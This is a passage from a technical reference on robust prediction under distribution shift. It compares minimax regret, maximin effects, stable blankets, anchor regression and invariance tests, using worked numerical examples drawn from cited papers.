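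Freni and colleagues give a regret guarantee that extends beyond mixtures of the training environments when the features have the same distribution everywhere but their relation to Y changes. If the class of predictors contains all weighted averages of the training environments' best predictors, the guarantee covers every environment whose best predictor is such an average, even if the noise levels differ. The corresponding guarantee for squared error can fail because a new environment may be noisier than any in training.

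Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, treat the observed groups as a sample from a larger population of groups. With many groups, they bound the worst-case regret over the whole population, including unseen groups that the observed ones approximate well. They apply the method to kidney transplant data from hundreds of centres, where this assumption is more plausible than it would be with two or three sites. *Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data* (2024) applies the criterion to predicting how much a treatment helps each patient. It minimizes the worst-case regret over a class of target populations and shows theoretically that accurate estimates at the individual sites lead to an accurate overall model.

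Agarwal and Zhang use data from a single environment. The analyst lists the possible test environments as reweightings of the training records, with no record's weight above a bound B. For n records and a loss between 0 and 1, the fitted predictor's regret in every listed environment is at most the best possible worst-case regret plus an extra term of order B/√n. For squared loss, the extra term falls to order B/n if the class of predictors is closed under averaging and contains one with almost no regret in every listed environment.

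Worst-case risk does not get this faster rate. Agarwal and Zhang construct two environments that satisfy the same conditions, yet the error in the worst-case risk shrinks no faster than about 1/√n. Regret is a difference between two risks on the same records, so much of the noise cancels out. Regret's faster rate partly offsets the practical advantage of risk, which doesn't need a benchmark.

### Experiments with random forests

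Freni and colleagues tested their approach with random forests. Their main method grows the trees as usual, then adjusts the value each tree predicts in each leaf to minimize the largest risk over the training environments. This adjustment is a convex optimization problem. The regret version is the same except that it subtracts a constant from each environment's risk.

In a simulation with three environments, the adjustment lowered the largest mean squared error from 24.9 to 16.8, close to the 16.6 of the best possible predictor, but raised the pooled error from 12.8 to 13.7. These figures are for the version that minimizes worst-case risk, but Freni and colleagues report qualitatively similar results for regret in their later simulations. The simulations cannot show which criterion is better, because the noise variance was the same in all environments. This made the best achievable risk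 the same too, so both criteria have the same ideal solution.

They also predicted house values in the 25 largest counties of California, holding out five counties at a time. The adjusted forest, again fitted for worst-case risk, had a lower largest error than an ordinary forest in four of the five groups, and the difference was statistically significant in three. The largest error fell from 0.765 to 0.586 in the third group but rose from 0.525 to 0.653 in the second. Across 200 random choices of five held-out counties, the adjusted forest had the lower largest error in 126.

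Freni and colleagues suggest that the second group had the opposite result because its counties are relatively easy to predict and so have little influence on the worst-case risk. Regret is meant to correct this weakness. The results are evidence that worst-case fitting can help at unseen sites, but they do not show which invariant subset to use, because neither experiment chose between feature subsets.

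### Which benchmark to use

So far, the benchmark for regret has been the best predictor on all the features. Savage's version instead compares each option with the best of the options being compared. The choice of benchmark matters in the contrast-agent example, where one stable predictor uses the scan and the other ignores it. The table gives their regrets under both benchmarks, as calculated for this reference.

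| Who gets the agent | All features: without scan | All features: with scan | List: without scan | List: with scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.035 | 0 | 0.035 | 0 |
| Only ill patients | 0.090 | 0.041 | 0.049 | 0 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only healthy patients | 0.090 | 0.104 | 0 | 0.014 |
| Worst case | 0.090 | 0.104 | 0.049 | 0.014 |

If only the healthy or only the ill get the agent, then who got the agent shows who is ill. A predictor that knew the clinic's policy would make no errors, so regret against the best predictor on all features equals risk. Minimax regret against that benchmark therefore agrees with minimax risk and ignores the scan, whereas minimax regret against the best candidate on the list uses it. No stable predictor can match the all-features benchmark, because that requires knowing a policy that may be different at the next clinic. The best candidate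 on the list therefore seems the more sensible benchmark for choosing between stable predictors.

Its drawback is that adding a candidate can change the choice between the others. Agarwal and Zhang describe three predictors with the following risks in two environments:

- A: 0 and 1
- B: 0.5 and 0.9
- C: slightly above 0.5, and 0.4

Minimax risk selects C, which they consider arguably the right choice. Minimax regret selects B, because A's perfect score in the first environment gives C a regret slightly above 0.5, while B's regret is 0.5 in both environments. If we remove A, which neither criterion would select here, minimax regret selects C too. Someone who uses this benchmark should therefore leave out candidates that they would never consider using.

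A third option is to measure regret against always predicting zero, which is the mean of Y if Y is centred. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2014), in *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data*, study linear regressions whose coefficients vary between groups of records. They look for the coefficients that explain the most variance in the worst group, which is equivalent to minimizing the worst-case regret relative to predicting zero. They prove that the solution is the point closest to zero among all weighted averages of the groups' coefficients, with distance measured by the covariance of the features. If zero is one of those averages, the solution is to predict zero.

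In their illustration, two independent features have variance 1. The first always has a weight of 1, and the second has a weight anywhere between −4 and 6. The maximin weights are 1 and 0, which explain a variance of 1 in every group. Minimizing worst-case regret against the best predictor in each group gives weights of 1 and 1, because 1 is the midpoint of the second weight's range. The worst-case regret is then 25, compared with 36 for the maximin weights. But in the group where the second weight is −4, the squared error of the regret solution is 8 higher than that of predicting zero. The maximin solution never does worse than predicting zero, although it is farther from the best predictor in some groups.

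They forecast the next minute's change in the Euro–Dollar exchange rate from 60 features, using more than half a million training records. Ordinary least squares fitted the early part of the training period well but did much worse on the test data. The maximin weights, computed from three consecutive blocks of training data, performed about as well on the test data as in training.

*Magging* (2014) combines separate estimates from each group into an estimate of the maximin effects, which saves computation on large data sets. *Confidence Intervals for Maximin Effects in Inhomogeneous Large-Scale Data* (2015) adds confidence regions. *Statistical Inference for Maximin Effects* (2020) shows that the solution depends on the feature distribution in the target population. Freni and colleagues prove that when the feature distribution also differs between training environments, a weighted average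 of the environments' own predictors, as in magging, does not in general minimize the worst-case risk.

Maximin effects come closest in this literature to selecting features, because a feature whose weight changes sign between groups tends to drop out. But a consistent sign is a weaker condition than invariance. A single feature whose weight is 1 in one group and 5 in another keeps a maximin weight of 1, although its relation to Y is not stable.

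Mo and colleagues object that the maximin solution depends on the arbitrary choice of zero. If two groups have weights of 1 and −1 on a single feature of variance 1, the maximin and minimax-regret solutions are both 0. Adding 3 to both weights leaves the difference between the groups unchanged. The minimax-regret solution moves to 3, which is still the midpoint, but the maximin solution moves only to 2, the smaller of the two weights. They also note that a single group with a weight of zero makes the maximin solution zero, whatever the other groups' weights are.

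### Estimating the best achievable risk

We can estimate the best achievable risk in a training environment by fitting a flexible model to its data alone. This works well with thousands of records but badly with a few dozen, because the model's error on the records used to fit it is then too low. In the running example with 30 records per site, a separate regression with an intercept and three weights would have an average fitting error of about 0.29 instead of 0.33, so the regret of every candidate at that site would look about 0.04 too high. This does not change the order of the candidates within a site, but it can change which site looks like the worst case, especially if the sites have different numbers of records. Measuring the error on held-out records avoids this bias but tends to overstate the best achievable risk, since the fitted model is not the best possible one.

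An unseen environment has no values of Y to fit, so we need a model of how environments can differ. Agarwal and Zhang's reweighting approach is enough in the example of Kühne and colleagues. To reproduce the first deployment environment from training data, we keep the unchanged patients with the device on and the changed patients with it off, count each of them four times, and drop everyone else. From these records we can estimate both the risk of each candidate and the best achievable risk. But this requires every combination of condition and device status to occur in training, and it uses only 1/4 of the training records.

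Worst-case regret is harder to compute when there are too many possible environments to list. Adapting the neural-network search of Liu and colleagues to regret would require refitting the best predictor every time the mechanism changes. Using the best candidate on the list as the benchmark avoids this refitting, because the regret of one candidate relative to another is the difference between their risks. The search can then maximize this difference over mechanisms, once for each pair of candidates.

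## When the most predictive invariant subset is also the worst-case best

Worst-case risk and worst-case regret are both maxima over a family of environments, so they depend on which environments the analyst thinks can occur. Much of the disagreement between the selection rules comes from this choice. The most predictive invariant subset can have the lowest worst-case risk of any predictor when the family includes strong shifts, but an ordinary regression on all the features can do better when the family includes only mild ones.

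### Families of shifts

The literature uses three types of family:

- The distribution of Y given the features in S stays the same, and everything else may change. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove their worst-case theorem for this family, which is different for every subset S.
- The equations of the mutable variables may change in any way, and all other equations stay the same. Liu and colleagues search this family for the worst case.
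- The mutable variables may shift only by a limited amount.

The table gives the worst-case risk of three predictors from the running example, all fitted on the original training data.

| What may change | X1 | X1, X3 | All three features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything that preserves Y given X1 | 1 | no limit | no limit |
| Anything that preserves Y given X1 and X3 | no limit | 1/2 | no limit |
| The equation of X2, in any way | 1 | 1/2 | no limit |
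| The offset of X2, up to 1.5 either way | 1 | 1/2 | 0.45 |

The families in the last three rows are nested, because no change to the equation of X2 affects Y given X1 and X3, and an offset is one such change. The worst-case risk of {X1, X3} is the same in all three rows. The worst-case risk of the regression on all the features is unlimited for the largest family but the lowest in the row for the smallest.

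Kühne and colleagues define the family of environments by which variables a person can act on and what that person knows when acting. This family can leave out extreme interventions that Liu and colleagues would include. It can also contain environments that they would exclude, because a mutable variable may depend on something it did not depend on in training. For example, technicians at a new site might set the offset of X2 according to the patient's exposure X1.

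### Best in every environment, with one restriction

Kühne and colleagues call the mutable children of Y and their descendants the forbidden descendants of Y. In the running example, X2 is the only one. They prove that, among all predictors that use no forbidden descendant, the stable-blanket predictor has the lowest risk in every environment. The earlier theorem of Pfister and colleagues is weaker because it compares only the average risk of invariant subsets.

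The proof has three steps:

1. The features that are not forbidden descendants, taken together, form an invariant subset.
2. Once we know the stable blanket, the rest of these features are uninformative about Y. The expected value of Y given all of them is therefore the stable-blanket predictor.
3. In any environment, no function of these features has a lower risk than the expected value of Y given them. By step 1, this expected value is the same function in every environment, and by step 2, it is the stable-blanket predictor.

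Among predictors that avoid the forbidden descendants, the same one is therefore best whether we judge by average risk, worst-case risk or regret, and whichever environments we include. If the list of mutable variables is right, using only the causal parents for safety gives up accuracy for no benefit.

The result also covers the most-predictive rule in the ideal case where the data have no independences beyond those the graph implies. Every subset that is invariant over the whole family then avoids the forbidden descendants, so the stable blanket is a most predictive invariant subset.

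New environments may add arrows that the training graph lacks. Kühne and colleagues prove that the stable blanket stays the same if the new arrows create no cycle and the mutable variables do not start to respond to Y or its forbidden descendants. To see how the blanket can otherwise change, suppose that in the contrast-agent example every training clinic gave the agent at random, in proportions that differed between clinics. The agent is then not a child of Y, and the stable blanket consists of the agent and the scan. If a new clinic gives the agent only to healthy patients, the agent becomes a mutable child of Y, the scan is its descendant, and the stable blanket is empty. The predictor based on the training graph has a risk of 0.104 at that clinic, compared with 0.090 for a predictor that ignores both features.

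### Best among all predictors, if shifts can be strong

A predictor that uses the forbidden descendants can have a lower worst-case risk, but only if no shift makes those features useless. Kühne and colleagues make this precise by assuming that every environment e in the family has a matching environment e′, also in the family, such that:

- the features in the stable blanket have the same distribution in e′ as in e;
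- in e′, the forbidden descendants add no information about Y to what the other features provide.

Under this assumption, the stable-blanket predictor has the lowest worst-case risk of all predictors. In e′, it is the best predictor on all the features, so no other predictor has lower risk there. Its risk is the same in e′ as in e, because the features it uses and their relation to Y are the same. Any other predictor's worst-case risk is therefore at least the stable-blanket predictor's risk in e, and this holds for every e. The argument resembles the 2018 theorem's, but here the family is the same for all subsets, so the result does rank the subsets.

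In the running example, e′ could be a site where the X2 instrument prints random numbers. No predictor can have a risk below 1/2 there. If the random numbers have mean 0 and variance 1, the pooled regression on all three features has a risk of 0.60. Only one possible site needs to be like this.

If X2 can change only by a constant offset at each site, the assumption fails, because a predictor tuned to the site's offset has a risk of 1/3. But if the offset can be arbitrarily large, {X1, X3} still has the lowest worst-case risk. Suppose the offset is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance t². No predictor has an average risk below 1/(2 + 1/(1 + t²)) over these draws, so every predictor has at least this risk at some offset. As t grows, the bound approaches 1/2, which is the risk of {X1, X3}.

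A second version of the theorem replaces the condition on information with one on the graph. It requires every child of Y downstream of a mutable child to be mutable. It also requires that, for every environment, the family contains a version of that environment in which independent noise replaces all the mutable children. The graph condition is equivalent to that of Liu and colleagues, because Y has an arrow into their set W exactly when it has a non-mutable child downstream of a mutable one.

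Liu and colleagues prove that the full stable set is best among stable predictors, over a family that contains every possible change to the mutable variables. Kühne and colleagues compare all predictors, over a family that can be smaller but must contain the strong interventions. They consider this requirement plausible if, for example, the mutable children of a health outcome are sensor readings or questionnaires that do not influence one another, and all of them could become pure noise at once.

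### When the excluded features remain useful

If the graphical condition fails, the stable blanket can be far from the best choice. In an example by Kühne and colleagues, Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Suppose Y records whether a water sample is contaminated, and a laboratory tests the sample with one of two kits. Kit A is always right, and kit B is wrong 10% of the time. The choice of kit is mutable and may depend on the contamination in any way.

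The kit is a mutable child of Y and the test result is its descendant, so the stable blanket is empty. Its predictor gives every sample a probability of 1/2 and has a Brier risk of 0.25. A predictor that uses both features does better. With kit A, it predicts the test result itself and makes no error. With kit B, it predicts 0.9 after a positive result and 0.1 after a negative one. Its squared error is then 0.01 for the 90% of samples that the kit gets right and 0.81 for the rest, or 0.09 on average. Its risk at any laboratory is 0.09 times the share of samples tested with kit B, so it never exceeds 0.09.

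The contrast-agent example has the same graph, but its stable blanket is the worst-case best. A clinic that gives nobody the agent makes the scan useless, so every clinic has a matching environment of the required type. By contrast, no choice of kits can make the water test useless. So when the condition fails, the graph alone does not determine whether the stable blanket is the worst-case best. For squared error and a continuous target, Kühne and colleagues prove that every graph that violates the condition has a model in which another predictor has lower risk than the stable blanket in every environment. But every graph also has a model in which the stable blanket is best, such as one where Y is a function of its parents without noise. For graphs that violate the condition, one therefore has to estimate the worst-case risks, as Liu and colleagues do.

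### Shifts of limited size

Even when the graphical condition holds, the stable blanket may not be the best choice if strong shifts cannot occur. In the running example, if the manufacturer guarantees offsets of at most 1.5, leaving out X2 is a mistake because the pooled regression is better than {X1, X3} for offsets up to about 1.87.

Anchor regression, which Dominik Rothenhäusler and colleagues published in 2021, addresses this case through its penalty parameter γ. For weights w1, w2 and w3 that sum to 1, its objective in the running example is

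w1² + w2² + w3² + γ·w2².

The risk at a site with offset c is the same expression with c² in place of γ. Setting γ = C² therefore gives the linear predictor with the lowest worst-case risk over all offsets up to C. That risk is (1 + C²)/(3 + 2C²), which is below 1/2 for every finite C.

The table compares worst-case risks over offsets up to C.

| Predictor | C = 1 | C = 1.5 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
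| X1, X3 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Pooled regression on all features | 0.400 | 0.450 | 0.720 | 4.360 |
| Anchor regression with γ = C² | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.476 | 0.498 |
| Anchor regression with γ = 9 | 0.458 | 0.461 | 0.476 | 0.683 |

With the right bound on the shifts, anchor regression is never worse than the stable blanket, but its advantage is small when shifts are large. If someone expects offsets up to 3 and sets γ = 9, but an offset of 10 occurs, the risk is 0.683 instead of 0.5. The stable blanket needs no bound. If X3 drifted at a new site, a larger γ would make the predictor worse, because it moves weight from X2 to X1 and X3.

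Knowing the form of a shift can help as much as knowing its size. In another example by Kühne and colleagues, Y has variance 1, and one instrument reads Y plus the site's offset plus noise. A second instrument reads only the offset plus noise, as if it measured a blank sample. The stable blanket is empty, so its risk is 1. Subtracting the second reading from the first cancels the offset and leaves Y plus noise at every site. Using a third of this difference to predict Y gives a risk of 2/3. But this predictor relies on the same offset affecting both instruments. If the first instrument fails and gives only noise while the second still has an offset of 3, the risk is 2.22.

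Kühne and colleagues group anchor regression with methods that derive the family of environments from interventions on a causal model. One of these, *Causality-oriented robustness* (Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb, 2026), deals with general interventions on the noise terms. Kühne and colleagues note that such methods typically assume interventions of a fixed form on a fixed graph. Their own theorem requires strong interventions, and they leave open which choice is best when interventions are limited.

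### When people respond to the predictor

So far, the environment has not depended on the predictor, but insurance customers, borrowers and website owners respond to predictors. Kühne and colleagues model this as a game in which a leader publishes a predictor and a follower then chooses the environment that suits them best. The follower can stand for many individuals, because if each person chooses feature values to suit their own situation, their choices together amount to one new equation for each mutable variable.

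Credit scoring is one of their examples. US scoring models traditionally counted credit cards on which the applicant was only an authorized user, so companies began selling places on strangers' well-maintained accounts. They cite an estimate by Kenneth Brevoort and colleagues that one such account would move 28% of subprime borrowers into a higher credit category without improving their ability to repay.

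If the predictor uses only the causal parents of Y, followers cannot change their predictions by manipulating effects of Y. The same is true of the stable blanket, because it leaves out the effects that followers can manipulate. Kühne and colleagues prove that the leader does at least as well with the stable blanket as with the parents for two types of follower:

- An adversary wants to make the leader's risk as large as possible. The stable blanket has a lower or equal risk in every environment, so its maximum is also lower or equal.
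- A self-interested follower wants a high (or low) average prediction, minus a cost for changing the features that does not depend on the predictor. Both predictors are expected values of Y given an invariant subset, so in any environment their average prediction is the average of Y. The follower therefore chooses the same environments under either predictor, and the stable blanket is at least as accurate there.

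The result can reverse for other followers. Suppose people can join a health programme that lowers the share who fall ill from 1/2 to 1/3. The programme also records who is ill. Membership is the causal parent of illness, and the stable blanket consists of membership and the record. Suppose people dislike high predictions more than proportionally, so they minimize the average squared prediction.

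| | Everyone joins | Nobody joins |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared prediction, parents | 1/9 | 1/4 |
| Average squared prediction, stable blanket | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Brier risk, parents | 2/9 | 1/4 |
| Brier risk, stable blanket | 0 | 1/4 |

With the parent-based predictor, every member gets a prediction of 1/3, so people join and the leader's risk is 2/9. With the stable blanket, members get a prediction of 0 or 1 depending on the record. People stay out to avoid this, and the leader's risk is 1/4. The stable blanket is at least as accurate in both environments, but it leads people to choose the environment where prediction is harder.

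The worst-case risk over all the follower's options is an upper limit on the leader's risk, whatever the follower wants, but it can be too pessimistic. In the two-instrument example, suppose the offset is −1 and the follower can disconnect the first instrument but wants a low average prediction. Disconnecting it would raise the average prediction from 0 to 1/3, so the follower leaves it connected. The leader's risk from using the difference between the readings is then 2/3, although its worst-case risk is 4/3. The stable blanket has a risk of 1 either way. A leader who knows what the follower wants can therefore do better than the worst-case rule.

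Kühne and colleagues also simulated the game with a neural network as the follower, which intervened on two features within a set limit, either to raise the leader's squared error or to lower the predictions. In a linear model with normal noise, the predictors based on the parents and on the stable blanket had constant errors as the limit loosened, and the stable blanket's was lower. The predictor based on all the features did well under a tight limit, but its error grew sharply as the limit loosened. The ranking was similar in a nonlinear model with fitted predictors, though the errors of the two invariant predictors also rose a little, partly because the follower could push the features into regions where the fitted models were inaccurate.

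### Hidden causes and feedback loops

The theorems on the stable blanket assume that the data contain every common cause of the variables and that the graph has no cycles. *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (Xiang, 2026) drops both assumptions.

With hidden variables, an invariant subset may not exist. Suppose that exposure X1 causes the disease Y, that an unrecorded factor influences both, and that sites shift X1. A model without X1 misses the effect of the shift on Y, while a model with X1 also uses it as evidence of the hidden factor, and the strength of that evidence varies by site. No choice of features avoids both problems, so even the causal parents are not a safe fallback.

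Several subsets may also take the place of the stable blanket. Xiang looks for chains that run from a shifted variable, through variables linked by hidden common causes, to a child of Y. To protect the prediction, one must cut every chain by removing a suitable variable on it and that variable's descendants. The Markov blanket of Y among the remaining features is then invariant, and Xiang calls it a stable frontier. If a chain can be cut in more than one place, there may be several frontiers. If every chain can be cut in only one place, the frontier is unique, and Xiang keeps the name stable blanket for it.

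Kühne and colleagues give an example with three features. A equals k·Y plus noise, B is a site's offset plus noise, and C equals B plus noise. All the noise terms and Y have variance 1. One hidden cause gives the noise in A and the noise in B a covariance of 1/2, and another does the same for Y and the noise in C. The only chain runs from the offset through B and A to Y. Removing B and its descendant C leaves {A}, with a risk of 1/(1 + k²). Removing A leaves {B, C}, with a risk of 3/4.

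| Predictor | Risk, k = 2 | Risk, k = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Based on {A} | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Based on {B, C} | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Based on A and the difference C − B | 0.19 | 0.63 |

The graph is the same for both values of k, so it does not determine which subset predicts better. Xiang suggests cutting each chain as far from Y as possible, because this tends to keep more variables. Here that means removing B, which is the worse choice when k = 1/2. The predictor in the last row is better than both frontiers, but no method that selects invariant subsets would find it, since {A, B, C} is not invariant.

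The guarantee for every environment carries over in a limited form. Kühne and colleagues prove that, once we decide where to cut the chains, the resulting frontier has the lowest risk in every environment among all predictors that avoid the removed features. To choose between cuts, we have to compare how well their frontiers predict on the data, as the most-predictive rule does.

To handle feedback loops, Xiang treats all the variables in a loop as a single unit. For example, doctors may adjust a drug's dose to the severity of a disease, while the dose in turn affects the severity. The Markov blanket contains the whole loop around Y, the loops that contain its children, and the parents of all of these. Xiang finds the stable blanket by removing every loop that contains both a child of Y and a variable that shifts, along with that loop's descendants. The stable blanket is unique if there are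 no hidden variables. This method works only if no environment intervenes on the loop that contains Y. A hospital with a different dosing policy would violate that condition, even though it does not act on the disease directly.

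## What a few training environments can show about invariance

The guarantees for the stable blanket assume that the mutable variables are known. An analyst without a reliable graph has to infer from a few training environments which subsets are invariant, and every selection rule then depends on that inference. Wrongly accepting a subset does more harm in prediction than in finding causes. In invariant causal prediction it can only shrink the intersection, but a predictor built on that subset can fail badly at a new site.

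The sample sizes and risks given below for the running example are this reference's own calculations.

### What the tests compare

Pfister and colleagues start by observing that, if a subset is invariant, regressions fitted separately in each environment should agree up to estimation error, and their residuals should have about the same distribution. Each test in use checks part of this.

The Chow test fits one regression to the pooled data of two environments and a separate regression in each, then checks whether the separate fits reduce the squared error by more than chance would. With k coefficients per regression and n records in total, the statistic is

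F = [(RSS_pooled − RSS_separate)/k] / [RSS_separate/(n − 2k)],

where RSS is the sum of squared residuals. For the regression on all three features in the running example, the separate fits reduce the error per record from 0.40 to 0.33, because each site's own intercept corrects for its offset.

The resampling test of scaled residuals fits only the pooled regression and compares the environments' average residuals.

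Both tests assume a linear model with normal noise. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, propose a test that works with any regression method. Applied to invariance, it has four steps:

1. Predict Y from the features in S, and take the residuals.
2. Predict the environment label from the same features, and take those residuals too.
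3. Multiply the two residuals of each record.
4. Divide the average product by its standard error, and compare the result with a standard normal distribution.

If S is invariant, the label gives no further information about Y once we know the features in S, so the products average out to zero. The two regressions can be only moderately accurate, as long as the product of their mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. This holds if each mean squared error shrinks faster than 1/√n.

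The test can only detect a dependence that has a consistent direction on average. It does well in the running example when X2 is among the features, because at any given readings, patients at the site with the higher offset tend to have milder disease. If instead every variable had mean zero at both sites and only the strength of the relation between Y and X2 differed, one site would have more severe disease than the other at high readings and milder disease at low ones. The products would then cancel, and the test would miss the dependence.

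A test can also reject a hypothesis that is true. In an example by Shah and Peters, two variables each equal a third variable Z times their own independent noise. They are independent given Z, but both tend to be large when Z is large, so a test for full independence of their residuals wrongly rejects conditional independence. The HSIC test that Rojas-Carulla and colleagues use can fail in a similar way. If the noise in Y grows with exposure and one site has higher exposures, the residuals are more spread out at that site, and the test can reject an invariant subset.

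### No test works for every distribution

Shah and Peters prove that these difficulties are unavoidable. If a test of whether two variables are independent given a continuous third one has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% for every distribution of the data, then it has at most a 5% chance of detecting a dependence, whatever the dependence is and however many records there are. They note that the result covers comparisons of two conditional distributions, and testing invariance across two environments is such a comparison.

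The proof hides one variable in the later decimal places of another. It starts with data in which the site clearly matters, cuts off each exposure value after, say, the tenth decimal place, and writes the site's number into the next digits. The values barely change, but the exposure now reveals the site, so the site adds no information about disease once the exposure is known. {X1} has therefore become invariant, with a relation between exposure and disease that jumps up and down as the eleventh digit changes. A valid test must rarely reject this second distribution. Since samples from the two distributions are almost identical, the test must also rarely reject the first.

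Such a relation between exposure and disease is implausible, but the belief that the relation is smooth comes from outside the data. To rule out the jumps, the Chow test assumes a linear model, and the residual-based test assumes that the regressions can learn the relation. The result does not apply to features with a few possible values, such as smoker or non-smoker, because one can compare the sites within each group. It also does not apply to the empty subset, because shuffling the site labels among the records gives a valid test of whether Y has the same distribution at every site.

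### How many records a test needs

Even when its assumptions hold, a test at the 1% level only limits the chance of rejecting an invariant subset. The chance of accepting an unstable subset depends on the size of the training shifts and the number of records.

Consider the regression on all three features, and suppose that we fit it on one part of the data and compare the average residuals of the two sites on the rest. At a site with offset c, the average residual is −0.2·c and the standard deviation is 0.6. With offsets of +1 and −1, the averages differ by 0.4. To detect a difference δ at the 1% level with 80% power, a two-sided comparison of two means needs

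n = 2·(2.576 + 0.842)²·σ²/δ²

records per site. With σ = 0.6 and δ = 0.4, this is about 53, if we treat the fitted weights as exact. With offsets of only +0.25 and −0.25, the difference is 0.16 and the test needs about 305.

| Training offsets | Weight on X2 | Records per site, separate test data | Records per site, scaled residuals | Risk at c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.25 | 0.32 | 305 | 300 | 10.6 |
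| ±1 | 0.20 | 53 | 35 | 4.36 |
| ±3 | 0.05 | 131 | 20 | 0.68 |
| ±10 | 0.005 | 1,192 | 20 | 0.50 |

The fourth column gives the approximate number of records the resampling test needs, rounded up to the nearest five. The test uses every record for both fitting and testing, and needs fewer records as the training shifts grow. The simple comparison becomes weaker again beyond shifts of about 1, because the pooled regression then puts so little weight on X2 that its residuals hardly differ between sites. The resampling test takes into account that the fit forces the residuals to be uncorrelated with X2. When X2 largely reveals the site, an invariant subset would leave almost no difference between the average residuals, so even a small difference is evidence against invariance.

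Small training shifts are more dangerous than large ones because they are hard to detect and leave X2 looking reliable, so the regression relies heavily on it. At c = 10, the model accepted after offsets of ±0.25 has a risk of 10.6, compared with 0.5 for {X1, X3}.

The unstable subset that predicts best is also the hardest to reject. With offsets of ±1, the simple comparison needs 18 records per site to reject {X2}, 30 for {X1, X2}, 41 for {X2, X3} and 53 for all three features. The more good features a regression has, the less weight it puts on X2 and the less its residuals shift. So if any unstable subset is wrongly accepted, a rule that chooses the most predictive accepted subset is likely to choose a wrongly accepted one.

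One response is to use a stricter test, at a level of 10% instead of 1%, which needs 28 records per site instead of 53. The test then rejects {X1, X3} in 10% of cases, but falling back to {X3} only raises the risk from 0.50 to 0.67, while wrongly accepting the regression on all features raises it to 4.36 at c = 10. If large shifts are likely, the upper end of the 1% to 10% range that Pfister and colleagues recommend is the better choice.

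### When averaging limits the damage

Stabilized regression instead averages over the accepted subsets. Suppose the training offsets are ±1 and the test wrongly accepts the regression on all three features along with {X1, X3}.

| Predictor | Risk at the training sites | Risk at c = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Most predictive accepted subset (all features) | 0.40 | 4.36 |
| Equal average of the two accepted subsets | 0.425 | 1.42 |
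| {X1, X3} alone | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Averaging halves the weight on X2 and so divides the offset's contribution to the risk by four. If the test misses the unstable regression in 20% of cases and always accepts {X1, X3}, the expected risk at c = 10 is 1.27 for the most-predictive rule and 0.68 for the average.

This protection lasts only while the predictiveness cutoff, which here depends on the wrongly accepted subset, still admits {X1, X3}. Beyond about 200 records in total, the cutoff excludes {X1, X3}, and the average becomes the wrong model, with a risk of 4.36.

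For training offsets of ±1, this collapse is rare, because with 100 records per site even the simple comparison fails to reject the unstable regression only about 2% of the time. For offsets of ±0.25, the collapse is the usual outcome over a wide range of sample sizes. The regression on all features then has a training risk of 0.34, so the cutoff excludes {X1, X3} once there are about 60 records in total, whereas the test needs about 600 to reject the regression reliably. With 100 records per site, the simple comparison accepts the regression in about 73% of cases. The only other subset that could pass the cutoff is {X2, X3}, which also relies on X2.

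Averaging helps most when the data are scarce and the training shifts are moderate. A looser predictiveness cutoff would keep {X1, X3} in the average for longer, but it would also include weak subsets such as {X3}.

### Invariant in training, unstable later

More records solve the problem of low statistical power, but Kühne and colleagues note that their methods may miss the stable blanket even with infinite data. Some features shift for the first time at a new site, and others changed in training but the change did not show up in the comparison.

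A subset can be invariant across a few training environments by coincidence. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two environments in which X1 causes Y and Y causes X2. The effect of Y on X2 is 1/2 in the first environment and 2 in the second. With the noise levels in the example, regressing Y on X2 gives a slope of s/(1 + s²), where s is the size of that effect, so the slope is 0.4 in both environments. The conditional mean of Y given X2 is therefore the same in both, even though the effect of Y on X2 is four times as large in the second.

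The subsets {X1} and {X2} have the same average training risk, 0.5. In a third environment where the effect of Y on X2 is −1, the risk of {X1} stays at 0.5 but that of {X2} rises to 2.12. A stricter definition of invariance, which also requires the variance of Y given the chosen features to be the same in every environment, would rule out {X2}, because the variance of Y given X2 is 0.8 in the first environment and 0.2 in the second. Adding a third training environment where the effect is 1 would also reveal that {X2} is not invariant, since the slope of Y on X2 there is 0.5 instead of 0.4.

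Shifts in different features can also cancel. Suppose that in the running example X2 reads 1 too high and X3 reads 1 too low at one site, and the reverse at the other. The best predictor at both sites is then (X1 + X2 + X3)/3, so the full set is invariant in training and has the lowest risk, 1/3. At a new site where X3 is accurate and X2 reads 10 too high, this predictor has a risk of 11.4, while {X1} has a risk of 1 at every site.

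A weak criterion can miss a change even with more environments. In an example by Kühne and colleagues, a feature copies a yes-or-no target with an error rate of 10%, 20% or 30% in three training environments. The best prediction in all three is the feature's value, so a method that only checks whether the best yes-or-no rule stays the same accepts it. The feature's average training accuracy is 80%, compared with 75% for the causal parent, but its accuracy falls to 20% in a fourth environment where the error rate is 80%. Comparing the target's conditional probabilities given the feature across the training environments would rule the feature out.

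Pfister and colleagues require that whenever a possible shift would still be informative about Y once we know the features in S, the expected value of Y given those features differs between at least two training environments. They also require the independences in the data to match those in the graph, and the cancelling offsets violate this second condition.

Gu and colleagues give a similar condition for linear models, which requires every subset containing a spurious feature to have different best-fitting weights in at least two environments. A feature is spurious if it is outside the invariant subset but helps predict the error that this subset leaves. Under this condition, a finite number of environments identifies the invariant predictor, and two can be enough. They cite an earlier result that, in a structural causal model with interventions on the features, the condition fails only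 by an exact coincidence. This is less reassuring with limited data, because a near-coincidence is as hard to detect as a small shift.

The number of environments therefore matters less than how they differ. Ten hospitals whose X2 instruments all have the same offset provide no evidence about X2, while two hospitals with different offsets do. Before relying on a feature, an analyst should ask whether anything that could disturb it varied in training, and did so separately from the disturbances to other features.

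### Strong training shifts make selection less necessary

In the running example, larger training offsets shrink the pooled weight on X2. Corollary 3.7 of Pfister and colleagues gives conditions under which the pooled weights of all features outside the stable blanket shrink to zero as the variance of the offsets grows without bound. It covers linear models without cycles and two training environments, whose offsets are independent random draws with mean zero.

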